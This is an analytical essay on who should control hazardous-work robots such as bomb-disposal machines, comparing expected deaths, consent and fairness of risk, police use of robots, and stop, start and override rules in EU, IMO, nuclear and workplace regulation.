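An inert device would not frighten the technician beside it, so the trial would probably make working in person look better than it is. The researchers could reduce this bias by adding loud noise, time pressure and a harmless but unpleasant penalty for setting off the device. They could not ethically recreate the fear of death. A remote operator would not face that fear, which may impair a technician's judgement more than a poor camera impairs the operator's.

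## Weighing the worker's risk against the risk to others

Moving the technician behind the blast wall makes her safer, but it makes the patients less safe if she judges the fuse less well from there. A bomb squad that has duties to both needs a way to compare the two risks. The simplest is to add up the deaths each way of working would cause on average. Many philosophers object that a total leaves out who bears the risk and whether they agreed to it.

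### Counting expected deaths

The expected number of deaths is the average per job if the team could repeat the same job many times:

expected deaths = (workers exposed × each one's chance of dying) + (chance of a wrong decision × number of other people it would kill)

These figures are illustrative. Two technicians work beside the bomb, each with a 2% chance of dying. They make a wrong decision 1% of the time, and that mistake kills ten people in the hospital. A remote operator makes the same mistake 2% of the time and an autonomous robot 3%, but neither puts a worker at risk.

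| Method | Expected deaths among workers | Expected deaths among others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two technicians on site | 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 | 0.01 × 10 = 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Remote operator | 0 | 0.02 × 10 = 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Autonomous robot | 0 | 0.03 × 10 = 0.30 | 0.30 |

On these figures, the team should send the technicians. Over a hundred such jobs, remote operation would save four technicians but kill ten more patients and staff. The technicians' 2% risk has to include the chance that their own wrong cut kills them, or working on site will look safer than it is.

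### The break-even point

Remote operation removes 0.04 expected deaths among the technicians, so it saves lives overall only if the extra errors cost fewer than 0.04 deaths among everyone else. The largest acceptable rise in the error rate is

(workers exposed × each one's chance of dying) ÷ number of other people at risk

For the hospital, this is (2 × 0.02) ÷ 10 = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points, so distance cancels the gain if it raises the error rate from 1% to 1.4%.

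Evacuating people changes which option is safer. With the error rates in the table, remote operation and working on site each carry 0.08 expected deaths when four other people are at risk. Once the staff have moved all but three people out, the team should use the remote operator. If the building is empty, remote operation is always safer, however many mistakes the operator makes, because a mistake can then destroy only property.

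A better robot would also reverse the ranking. One that made a fatal mistake in 0.5% of jobs would cause 0.05 expected deaths, about a third as many as the technicians. Even at 1.2%, a higher rate than the technicians', the robot would cause 0.12 expected deaths instead of 0.14, because nobody would be beside the bomb.

The team may have other choices. One technician could walk in, study the fuse and leave, then operate the robot from outside. If the visit carried a 0.5% chance of death and lowered her error rate to 1.2%, the total would be 0.125, lower than for any method in the table.

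The robot's speed also matters. If the fuse had a 1% chance per hour of going off by itself and the robot took half an hour longer than the technicians, the delay alone would add 0.05 expected deaths among the ten people. That is more than the 0.04 that remote operation saves, so a slow robot could be the worse choice even if its operator's judgment were perfect.

### Uncertain error rates

No bomb squad knows these error rates. Experiments show that distance can impair judgement, but not how often it would lead to a fatal decision about a bomb. Telling an error rate of 1% from one of 1.4% would also be very hard, because researchers would need about 11,600 staged decisions with each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

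A cautious commander might therefore use a robot only if it still seemed the better choice under a pessimistic estimate of its error rate. But she would have to be equally pessimistic about the technicians, who may have faced only a few comparable bombs. Otherwise, she would be favouring the technicians just because they were doing the job first.

Two technicians can make the same mistake, but a software fault can affect every robot of the same model until somebody finds it, which is a better reason for caution about robots in particular. A squad can limit the damage by first using a new robot where few other people are at risk. Under the break-even formula, those are also the jobs where the largest rise in errors is acceptable, so the squad could build up a record of the robot's performance there before relying on it in a hospital.

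### Consent

Adding up deaths treats a technician's death and a patient's as equally bad. One objection is that the technician chose dangerous work, while the patients did not choose to be near a bomb.

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets the upper limit of tolerable risk at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for most workers and 1 in 10,000 for outsiders whom an activity endangers for society's benefit. American loggers died at work in 2023 at a rate almost exactly equal to the workers' limit. Both limits are guidelines for continuing activities, so they can't settle what to do in a single emergency. HSE says they rarely decide a case even in ordinary industry.

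If the squad counted each third party's death as ten times as bad as a worker's, which HSE does not propose, the acceptable rise in the error rate would fall from 0.4 percentage points to 0.04. To justify the remote operator in the table, the squad would instead have to count a technician's death as more than two and a half times as bad as a patient's, which is hard to defend when only the technician agreed to the danger.

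The technician's consent makes it more acceptable to ask her to take a risk that the work requires, but it does not make her death a smaller loss.

The patients' lack of consent doesn't by itself rule out remote operation either, because they haven't agreed to either the technicians' 1% error rate or the operator's 2%. It gives them grounds to object to whichever method puts them in more danger without a good enough reason. Some patients might accept a slightly higher risk to spare the technicians, but the one on the operating table can't be asked.

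### A rescuer's duty

Bomb technicians may also have a duty to accept some danger for the people they protect. A technician who refused every risk would not be doing the job. NATO's 2023 bomb disposal doctrine, *AJP-3.18*, makes the safety of allied forces and civilians the primary concern but does not rank one above the other. It lists preserving life first among its principles but allows the priority of those principles to vary with the situation, and it tells planners to balance safety against the pace of operations. A commander still has to decide how much danger a technician should accept.

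That should depend on what going in would achieve. In the illustration, each technician accepts a 2% risk of death, and their presence lowers the risk to each of ten people by one percentage point compared with remote operation. A rescuer could reasonably accept that risk. If the technicians' presence lowered each person's risk by only 0.1 points, they would add 0.04 expected deaths to prevent 0.01, and it is hard to believe anyone has a duty to do that.

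The duty would matter nearer the break-even point. If the remote operator's error rate were 1.3%, she would cause 0.13 expected deaths, slightly fewer than the technicians' 0.14. Someone who thought rescuers should bear more of the risk than patients could still send the technicians in.

### Simpson and Müller on fair risk

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, develop the objection to totals in most detail. They defend autonomous weapons against Sparrow's argument that nobody could be held responsible for the deaths they cause. For them, the central question is whether such weapons redistribute risk fairly, because robots remove danger from one side's soldiers and may shift it onto the other side's civilians.

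They begin with an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, and add two policies of their own:

| Policy | Resulting risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Everyone: 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | Everyone: 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| Protect most people at a minority's expense | 19 million people: 1 in 19 million; 1 million people: 1 in 100,000 | 11 |
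| Remove the risk for half and halve it for the rest | 10 million people: none; 10 million people: 1 in 1 million | 10 |
| Cut everyone's risk to a quarter | Everyone: 1 in 2 million | 10 |

Protecting most people by endangering a minority would result in nine fewer deaths than halving everyone's risk. But a million people would face five times their previous risk solely for others' benefit, and Simpson and Müller think this would wrong them. Removing the risk for half the population is also unequal, but it leaves everyone safer than before. Cutting everyone's risk to a quarter would be fairer still, but an army can't achieve this with robots, because they remove the soldiers' risk entirely and leave civilians with some.

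They therefore set two conditions for autonomous weapons:

- The weapons must put civilians at less risk than an all-human army would.
- They must make that risk as low as technology allows.

Simpson and Müller argue that the weapons don't have to be perfect, and compare them to a dam built above a village that often floods. The dam adds the danger of a collapse, but the villagers still benefit if they are less likely to drown than before. They apply the same reasoning to engineering generally. A bridge has to withstand a certain load, temperature range and strength of earthquake, and if the builders met the right standard, nobody is to blame when a flood that exceeds that standard destroys the bridge.

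In the hospital case, Simpson and Müller's first condition is stricter than counting deaths. With technicians on site, each of the ten other people has a 1% chance of dying from a wrong decision. Counting deaths would allow the squad to switch to a robot with a 1.2% error rate, but the condition would forbid it, because the switch would protect the technicians by increasing the risk to the patients. A robot with a 0.5% error rate would meet the condition, provided that no safer method was feasible.

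The condition is hard to apply to civil work without deciding what to compare the robot with. If technicians are ready to go in, the comparison is with their 1% error rate. But if the nearest technician is hours away, the alternative may be to leave the bomb alone. If that carried a 5% chance of killing the ten people, even the remote operator's 2% would be an improvement. A city could then make almost any robot acceptable if it stopped training people to do the work by hand. To prevent this, it would need a separate standard for the service that residents are entitled to expect.

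The condition also seems too strict for rescue work. It would forbid a robot that raised each patient's risk from 1% to 1.001% while removing a 2% risk from each technician. Civilians in war have little reason to accept extra danger to protect the soldiers attacking their country, but patients depend on the bomb squad. A resident who didn't know whether she would ever need the squad might accept a tiny extra risk to keep its experienced members alive.

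Simpson and Müller's strict position depends on rejecting the view that soldiers may increase civilians' risk to reduce their own. They acknowledge that if that view is right, autonomous weapons that make civilians less safe could sometimes be permissible. In civil rescue, giving extra weight to any increase in a third party's risk seems more reasonable than banning every increase.

### Limiting individual risk

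A squad could also count deaths while limiting the risk to any one person. HSE's framework does roughly this. It rules out risks above an upper limit whatever their benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons, and below that limit it weighs costs against benefits. HSE considers this better than relying on either approach alone. Weighing costs and benefits alone would set no upper limit on anyone's risk, and critics of a purely equity-based approach say it leads regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases.

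The limit matters because a low total can still include a large risk to one person. An expected 0.20 deaths could mean that ten people each have a 2% chance of dying, or that the patient nearest the bomb has an 11% chance and nine others have 1% each. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* tells readers to consider the people at greatest risk as well as the risk to society. If the squad set a limit of 5%, it would have to look for a way to protect the nearest patient before choosing the method with the fewest expected deaths.

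A low average risk can hide the fact that someone has wrongly put others in danger. In the late 1990s, gas killed about one person in 1.5 million each year in Britain. HSE still enforced the gas safety rules firmly, partly because some landlords put their tenants, often young people, at risk by skipping cheap safety checks. Similarly, if a hospital patient was in danger because the police had refused to pay for a better video link, the expected number of deaths would not show who had caused the danger.

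This framework is still in use. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, describes HSE's 2001 document as widely used in industry, but criticises how people apply its targets. The Office for Nuclear Regulation also still treats tolerable risk as central to its decisions.

### Police robots and the use of force

All these comparisons assume that the robot does not change how often people do something dangerous. Critics of armed robots doubt this. Simpson and Müller take seriously the objection that a weapon that gives its owners so much power may make them too willing to go to war. Police could likewise become more willing to kill if they could do so without risking an officer's life.

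In July 2016, police in Dallas used a bomb-disposal robot to kill Micah Johnson, who had shot at officers during a protest. Nathan's *Robots and ethics* says the police chief, David Brown, decided to send in the robot with about half a kilogram of plastic explosive. The robot was radio-controlled and had no autonomous features, so people made every decision. Johnson held an easily defended position and said he had explosives, so anyone who approached him would have been in grave danger.

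Nathan thinks the ethical question is whether the police should have killed Johnson instead of trying to arrest him. He sees nothing controversial about using a robot once the police had decided to kill Johnson. That is convincing only if having the robot did not influence the decision. When police can kill a suspect safely, waiting for him to surrender can seem less attractive. The Dallas case alone can't show whether that happened there.

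Six years later, San Francisco considered allowing its police to use robots in a similar way. California law required the city's Board of Supervisors to approve a policy on police equipment, and the board did so on 29 November 2022 by 8 votes to 3. The San Francisco Police Department said in *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) that in extreme circumstances, officers could use a robot to deliver an explosive charge against a violent or armed person. Only the chief and two other senior officers could authorise potentially deadly force by robot. The department had no plans to fit guns to the robots, which it already used mainly for bombs and hazardous materials.

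A week later, the board voted unanimously to ban using robots for deadly force. Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022) reports that the first vote prompted warnings about the militarisation and automation of policing. Preston (2022), in *From SF Supervisor Dean Preston*, argued that the city should reduce police force instead of giving officers new ways to kill. Another supervisor, Gordon Mar, had become "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities, according to Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022). OPB's *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now* (2022) reports that the board sent the issue back to a committee, so the ban was not necessarily permanent.

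The concern about automation had little to do with these robots, because a person would have controlled each one. Preston's concern about force applies however the robot works. Requiring a senior officer's approval might prevent hasty decisions, but it doesn't settle when killing someone is the last resort.

The main reply to the critics is that distance also removes an officer's need to fire in self-defence. Wood makes a related point about war in *The Problem with Killer Robots*. A soldier who hesitates may die, but a robot can wait or move closer to check whether someone who seems armed is really a child with a toy gun. Wood concludes that if autonomous weapons are as capable as their supporters claim, they rarely need to kill, and a person could make the decision when they do.

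Wood compares this with a police raid, in which officers should try to arrest even armed suspects and may kill only if they have no equally effective way to protect themselves or others. An officer in a doorway may have a fraction of a second to decide whether a suspect is reaching for a gun. If she sends a robot through the door instead, she may lose only the robot if she misjudges the suspect.

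Robots could therefore prevent some police shootings, but Wood's argument is about what force would be justified, not how police would behave. In Dallas, the police used the robot to kill from a distance. Wood also accepts that his necessity objection would fail if non-lethal weapons were less effective.

The reply does suggest a stricter test for lethal force. When officers can stay out of range, danger to them should not justify killing a suspect. The police would have to show that he threatened someone they could not protect any other way. A man about to shoot a hostage would meet that test, but a cornered gunman nobody needed to approach might not. Johnson's claim to have explosives makes Dallas a difficult case, because bombs could have endangered people far from him.

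Whether police robots save lives overall depends on how many shootings they prevent and how many killings they add in standoffs that police would otherwise have waited out. If a force with robots prevented four shootings but killed five people it would previously have arrested, its officers would be safer but more people would die. To measure the overall effect, police would have to record every standoff, including those that ended peacefully, and compare outcomes with and without a robot available.

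## How authority is divided in design and law

After a bomb squad has weighed the risks, it still has to turn its decision into controls, time limits and rules. Engineers rarely give all the authority to either the operator or the robot. They separate the powers to start, stop and override, and they treat irreversible actions differently from reversible ones.

### Starting an irreversible action

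A bomb robot can back out of a room or put down a tool, but it can't repair a fuse it has cut. An operator who had to approve every turn of the wheels would soon do so without looking. It makes more sense to let the robot drive and position itself, but require a separate command from a person before it cuts.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), contains a general version of this rule. A machine may start only when someone deliberately uses a control provided for that purpose, though a machine in automatic mode may start by itself if this doesn't lead to a hazardous situation. The regulation excludes machinery specially designed for the police or armed forces, so it would not bind the maker of a purpose-built bomb robot, but its rules are still a useful model for designing one.

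The regulation also requires either that the operator be able to make sure nobody is in the danger zone or that the machine be unable to start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must warn people early enough for them to get out or prevent the start. A warning wouldn't help a patient on a ventilator, so the hospital robot would need to detect reliably who is in range. Even then, the team might have to cut with patients still there because waiting could be worse, and rules for ordinary machinery don't provide for that choice.

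A squad could require two people to approve the cut. Suppose each approves 5% of bad cuts and refuses 5% of good ones. If they judge independently, both will approve a bad cut only 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05), but at least one will refuse a good cut 9.75% of the time (1 − 0.95²). Requiring two approvals makes sense when waiting is fairly safe, but one well-informed person may be the better choice when a fuse is failing.

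### Stopping without making things worse

Under the Machinery Regulation, a stop command takes priority over a start command. If a machine has several control positions, using one locks out the others, except for their stop controls, so one person can operate the machine at a time, but several can stop it. At the hospital, only the operator might be able to order the cut, with the commander and a nurse in the operating theatre each having a button to block it.

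Stopping a robot is not always safe, though. If a firefighting robot is spraying water on a gas cylinder to keep it from exploding, a stop button that also shuts off the water will let the cylinder heat up. The robot needs one control that stops its wheels and arm and another that turns off the water.

Under the regulation, an emergency stop must halt the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and it may have to trigger a protective movement. A machine does not need an emergency stop if one would not reduce the risk.

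For the bomb robot, the safe response to a stop command changes during the job. The robot can pull back before the blade touches the fuse, but once the blade is partly through, stopping might be more dangerous than finishing. Explosives experts should determine beforehand which is safer for each type of fuse, because an operator who presses stop in alarm won't have time to work it out.

### Cancelling a stop

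After an emergency stop, releasing the button must not restart the machine. It only makes a restart possible, and someone then has to give a new start command. This prevents a colleague who releases the button from setting the machine in motion by accident.

It is harder to decide who may cancel a stop that the robot has made on its own. For autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless truck in a quarry, the Machinery Regulation requires the control system to carry out its safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor gives it orders from a distance. If the truck brakes for a person in its path, a supervisor's order to keep going should not override the braking, so the law gives the machine final authority within these narrow limits.

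That works well when a needless stop does little harm. How the bomb robot's stops should be treated depends on what causes them. If a force sensor shows that the gripper is about to crush the fuse, the operator has little reason to override the stop. If the robot's software has detected a patient, soft protection is enough, and she should be able to cancel the stop after looking again. But she shouldn't be able to cancel the nurse's stop without speaking to the nurse, who may know something that the cameras don't show.

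### When contact is lost

A robot's controls can send it a short signal many times a second to confirm that the link is working. Under the Machinery Regulation, remote-controlled machinery must stop automatically and immediately if this signal doesn't arrive within a set time, if the driver loses control, or if the machine detects a fault in a safety-related part.

Designers must choose how long a robot can go without a signal before it stops. Suppose the controls send ten signals a second and the radio loses 5% of them at random. A robot that stops after three missing signals in a row will stop needlessly about four times an hour. One that stops after five will do so about once in 94 hours. At half a metre per second, the longer wait lets the robot travel only 10 centimetres further. Radio interference often comes in bursts, however, so a real robot would probably stop more often.

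Once the robot has concluded that the link is down, its safest action depends on what it is doing. These are plausible choices for a few jobs:

| What the robot is doing | Response to a lost link | What a complete shutdown could do |
|---|---|---|
| Driving towards the bomb | Stop, then back out along the same route | Leave the robot blocking the corridor |
| Holding a fuse steady | Keep the same grip and wait | Drop the fuse |
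| Spraying water on a fire | Stop driving and keep spraying | Let the fire spread |
| Propping up a beam above a trapped person | Hold the load | Bring the beam down |

Under the regulation, a remote-controlled firefighting robot must stop operating when the signal fails, but a failed connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. The maker would have to reconcile these requirements, and the most sensible reading seems to be that the robot should stop its wheels but leave the water on.

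If the link works but nobody answers, the robot should call a second person before it falls back on a default. For a cut, the default should normally be to wait, because the robot can't learn from an operator's silence who is still in the building. The commander should set any exception, such as a temperature limit for the fuse, beforehand.

### Time to decide and robots to watch

An operator can use a veto only if

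warning time > video delay + time to understand + command delay

Designers should set the warning time to suit slow operators rather than average ones. If half the operators in drills need more than 12 seconds to understand the reason for a proposed cut, a 12-second warning gives only the other half a real chance to veto it. A squad could measure the time within which 95% of its operators understand the reason, and make the warning that long. If the fuse can't be left that long, asking for approval would be a formality.

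Rules differ on how many machines one person may control. American rules for small drones forbid anyone to pilot more than one at a time without a waiver. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, takes a looser approach in its new code for autonomous ships. Da Luz explains in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* that one remote operations centre may serve several ships if it can sort its alerts by ship and delegate them. For hazardous work, the limit could change with the task. One person might watch four robots as they drive through an empty mine tunnel but hand over three before approving a blast with the fourth.

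### What the system records

If a patient dies, investigators will need to know whether the operator could have prevented it. The system should record the video as it appeared on her screen, because it may have arrived late or in worse quality than the robot's own recording. It should also log the time of each warning, every command she gave and whether the robot carried it out, any failed attempts to stop the robot, and any change to its limits.

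According to da Luz, the shipping code requires systems to keep data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct remote operations and automated decisions. Thirty days may be enough for routine voyages, but a bomb squad should preserve all its data after a death, because an inquest can begin much later.

Records of this kind can also become surveillance of the operator. If a manager uses them to rank operators by speed, the operators have a reason to approve cuts faster.

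### The RAIN principles

Some of the most specific advice on these choices comes from the nuclear industry. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Fisher, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) is a white paper from Robotics and AI in Nuclear (RAIN), a British research programme. Three of the paper's six authors worked for the nuclear regulator, ONR. It sets out general principles for all robots in hazardous environments, then separate ones for human-controlled and autonomous robots.

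For a robot under human control, the main principles are:

- The robot should do the job demonstrably as safely as a trained operator.
- Developers should test whether users are competent and confident with it.
- Several independent safety systems should work in parallel, so that one failure doesn't cause an accident.
- Nobody should stand near the robot until its developers have shown that it can't hurt them, even if it fails.
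- Operators should know what the system records about them and give informed consent.

Human control is limited. One general principle is to use software that caps speed or force even when the user tries to exceed the cap. The software can also create an invisible barrier that stops the robot before it hits a wall and gets stuck, so nobody has to go in and free it.

Luckcuck and colleagues add principles for how an autonomous robot takes over decisions. They recommend starting with a remote-controlled robot and delegating one small set of tasks or decisions at a time, after consulting the front-line workers. For a task important to safety, the software can first give advice without any physical control, so that people can check its decisions. Remote control should remain available as a backup if the autonomous software fails, and the developers have to show that the backup link is safe too.

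They advise developers to use opaque machine-learned software only where necessary, and to check its output with a simpler "governor" that engineers can analyse before the robot acts. They also advise against robots that keep learning after deployment unless this is absolutely necessary. That would exclude most machines like Matthias's Mars rover, whose operators couldn't predict what it had learned.

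Fisher, Dennis and Luckcuck (2022), in *Can we use autonomous robotic systems in hazardous environments?*, explain that engineers can use mathematical proof to check a robot's high-level choices but may not be able to prove that it classifies an image correctly. They might prove that the bomb robot will never cut without an order while it believes the ward is occupied, but they could not prove in the same way that it will recognise a patient under a blanket. The governor can therefore make the wrong decision if the information it receives is wrong.

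The white paper came out before engineers began using large AI models to steer robot arms. Those models are much more opaque than the software the paper favored. Its advice would not necessarily rule them out, but separate, simpler software would have to check each of a model's commands before it reached the blade. The requirement to show that a robot can't hurt anyone nearby under any circumstances is very strict for a heavy arm, and in practice it usually means keeping people out of reach.

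### Guidance from nuclear regulators

Nuclear regulators have not settled on one rule about who should control an AI system. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2023 plan for AI distinguishes between systems that inform a person's decision, systems that decide under human supervision, and systems that decide with no human involved. In 2024 the American, British and Canadian regulators published joint advice, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which ties caution to how much autonomy the AI has and what would happen if it failed. A robot that photographs pipes would need much less scrutiny than one that opens valves.

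Operators usually can't cancel a correct automatic shutdown, but nuclear rules let people set aside written requirements in an emergency. American plant staff may depart from a licence condition if public safety requires immediate action and they can see no adequate alternative within the rules. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure first.

### Six sets of rules

Laws and standards outside the nuclear industry also protect some powers more than others. The most relevant cover pilots, ships' masters, AI systems, machinery, industrial robots and workers in danger:

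| Rule | Power it mainly protects | Must the person be able to use it? |
|---|---|---|
| US rule on the pilot in command | Final authority over the flight | Not under this rule alone |
| IMO code for autonomous ships | The master's power to intervene and override | Yes, with enough time and information |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | The overseer's power to stop and override | Yes, as far as is appropriate and proportionate |
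| EU Machinery Regulation | The supervisor's power to stop, start or move a machine to safety | Yes, with a view of the working area |
| ISO 10218:2025 | A nearby worker's power to stop a robot | Yes, through the design of the controls |
| ILO Convention 155 | A worker's power to leave | Partly, by forbidding reprisals |

### Pilots and ships' masters

US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft and "the final authority" on its operation. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break the general flight rules as far as necessary. This authority protects a pilot from a dispatcher or manager who wants something different, but it doesn't ensure that the aircraft will respond to the pilot's commands. Separate design rules help with that, for example by requiring airliners to let each pilot disconnect the autopilot quickly.

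The captains of the two 737 MAX aircraft that crashed had final authority under a similar international standard, but the software kept pushing the nose down. The American rule for small drones is better in this respect because it gives the remote pilot final authority and also requires that she be able to direct the drone well enough to comply with the regulations.

The IMO's code covers cargo ships that can sail under remote or autonomous control. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* confirms that the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even when ashore. According to da Luz, the code provides for a human master in every mode of operation. If anyone is on board, the master should be too. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one should be responsible at a time. Each needs enough time to understand the situation before taking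 command.

The code also sets conditions that make the master's authority usable. Operators should have ample time and enough information to understand what the system is doing. The override for the navigation system should be simple, immediately available and independent of that system, so that one software fault can't disable both. Da Luz warns of a "capability gap", in which someone has responsibility without the information, time or means to act on it. For example, a master ashore must still help people in distress at sea, but can't if the ship carries no rescue equipment that works without a crew.

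The IMO's safety code for autonomous ships took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Until then, the code's effect depends on how governments use it when they approve ships.

### The EU's AI Act and Machinery Regulation

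Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves strangely, and resist relying on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop it in a safe state. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. As written, these requirements come close to the engineers' rule that authority should not exceed ability.

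In July 2026 the European Union postponed these duties because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as managing critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Under the same amendments, Article 14 will no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, including robots. Instead, the European Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. A weak version of Article 14 could require a stop button without ensuring that operators can tell when to use it.

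The amendments also narrowed which AI counts as a safety component. *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that software used only for purposes such as assisting the user no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A program that identifies fuses for an operator should therefore still count, even if its maker calls it assistance, because a wrong answer could lead her to order a fatal cut.

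According to EUROGIP, the Machinery Regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027. Under its rules on autonomous mobile machinery, the supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state, and only when its protective devices are working and the supervisor can see its movements and working area, directly or through cameras. The machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is switched off.

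The regulation doesn't require the supervisor to watch the machine constantly. Depending on the risk, the machine must work inside an enclosed zone, detect people and obstacles, or do both. It must also alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations that need intervention. This is sensible for a driverless truck that can detect most of its own hazards, but riskier for a robot controlled by an AI model that often fails to alert its supervisor when it should.

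These rules would cover many mining machines and probably a fire brigade's robot. They exclude equipment built for the police or armed forces, and machinery for nuclear installations if compliance could undermine nuclear safety. A police bomb robot would probably fall outside Article 14 too, because the AI Act's list of high-risk police uses mostly concerns judgements about people, such as profiling suspects. Bomb disposal, one of the clearest examples of hazardous robot work, is therefore largely outside Europe's most detailed rules on human oversight, and squads have to rely on their own procedures.

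### Robots near workers and the right to leave

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, concerns people who work near a robot or inside its enclosure. Its 2025 edition is voluntary and doesn't cover police or military robots. One of its controls is designed to let a worker stop a robot even under stress. A worker who has to stand near a moving robot holds a three-position switch, and the robot moves only while she keeps the switch in the middle. It stops if she lets go or squeezes hard, because a frightened person may do either. While she has control inside the enclosure, nobody outside should be able to start the robot.

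Workers also have the power to leave a dangerous situation, which doesn't require any control over the machine. Convention 155 of the International Labour Organization (ILO) protects them from undue consequences for leaving if they reasonably believe the situation presents an imminent and serious danger to their life or health. The employer can't make them return while that danger continues.

The convention would help a miner who walked away from a faulty driverless truck, but it gives little protection to the bomb operator, who is behind a blast wall and in no danger herself. If she refuses to order a cut because she fears for the patients, she needs a different rule to protect her from punishment. Some national laws also give emergency workers a narrower right to refuse. In Ontario, police officers and firefighters can't refuse work when the danger is a normal part of their job or when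 refusing would directly endanger someone else. That limit is reasonable for a rescuer who is needed at the scene, but much less so if a robot could take her place.

### Rules that make bad systems look safe

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies can then make matters worse, because an official can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who supposedly checks it. That person may also take the blame when the algorithm fails.

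Green wrote about software for decisions such as bail and welfare, where the overseer often has more time than a robot operator. His criticism applies even more strongly to a robot that gives its operator two seconds to object. If the law required a human overseer, the squad could supply one without making the patients any safer. A city might also approve a robot that it would have rejected if everyone had admitted that the machine was making the decision.

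Article 14 and the shipping code refer to time, information, understanding and a working override, so they arguably demand more than a person's presence. But unless someone checks whether operators catch mistakes, a manufacturer could satisfy that wording with a training course and a stop button.

A stronger reply is to test this before deployment, which Green himself recommends. He wants government agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works, and to submit the system to public review before using it. For the bomb robot, trainers could plant dangerous recommendations among ordinary ones during drills and measure

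share of dangerous cuts stopped = P(notices the problem) × P(then decides to stop) × P(the stop works in time)

If these probabilities were 80%, 90% and 95%, the operator would stop about 68% of the dangerous cuts. If the robot recommended a dangerous cut in 3% of jobs, nearly 1% of jobs would still end in one. The trainers would also have to count the good cuts she stopped. Measuring each step separately would show them what to fix, since a better camera may help her notice a problem but won't make a slow radio link faster.

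Such tests have limits. Operators look harder for mistakes when they know they are in a drill, so trainers should plant some test cases during routine work, using harmless devices. A software update could change the robot's errors and invalidate the old results. The squad also has to set a passing score in advance, or it may accept whatever score the robot and operator achieve.

Shipping may provide the first large trial of this approach. The IMO plans to gather experience before the mandatory code, and da Luz argues that this period should test whether operators can override a ship under time pressure, with poor connections, and during alerts from several ships at once. Counting voyages without accidents would reveal much less, because most would never require an override. If operators kept failing the tests, a regulator could require slower machines, more staff or less autonomy. The regulator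 could also let the machine decide, but should then judge it on its own safety record and give no credit for the person watching.
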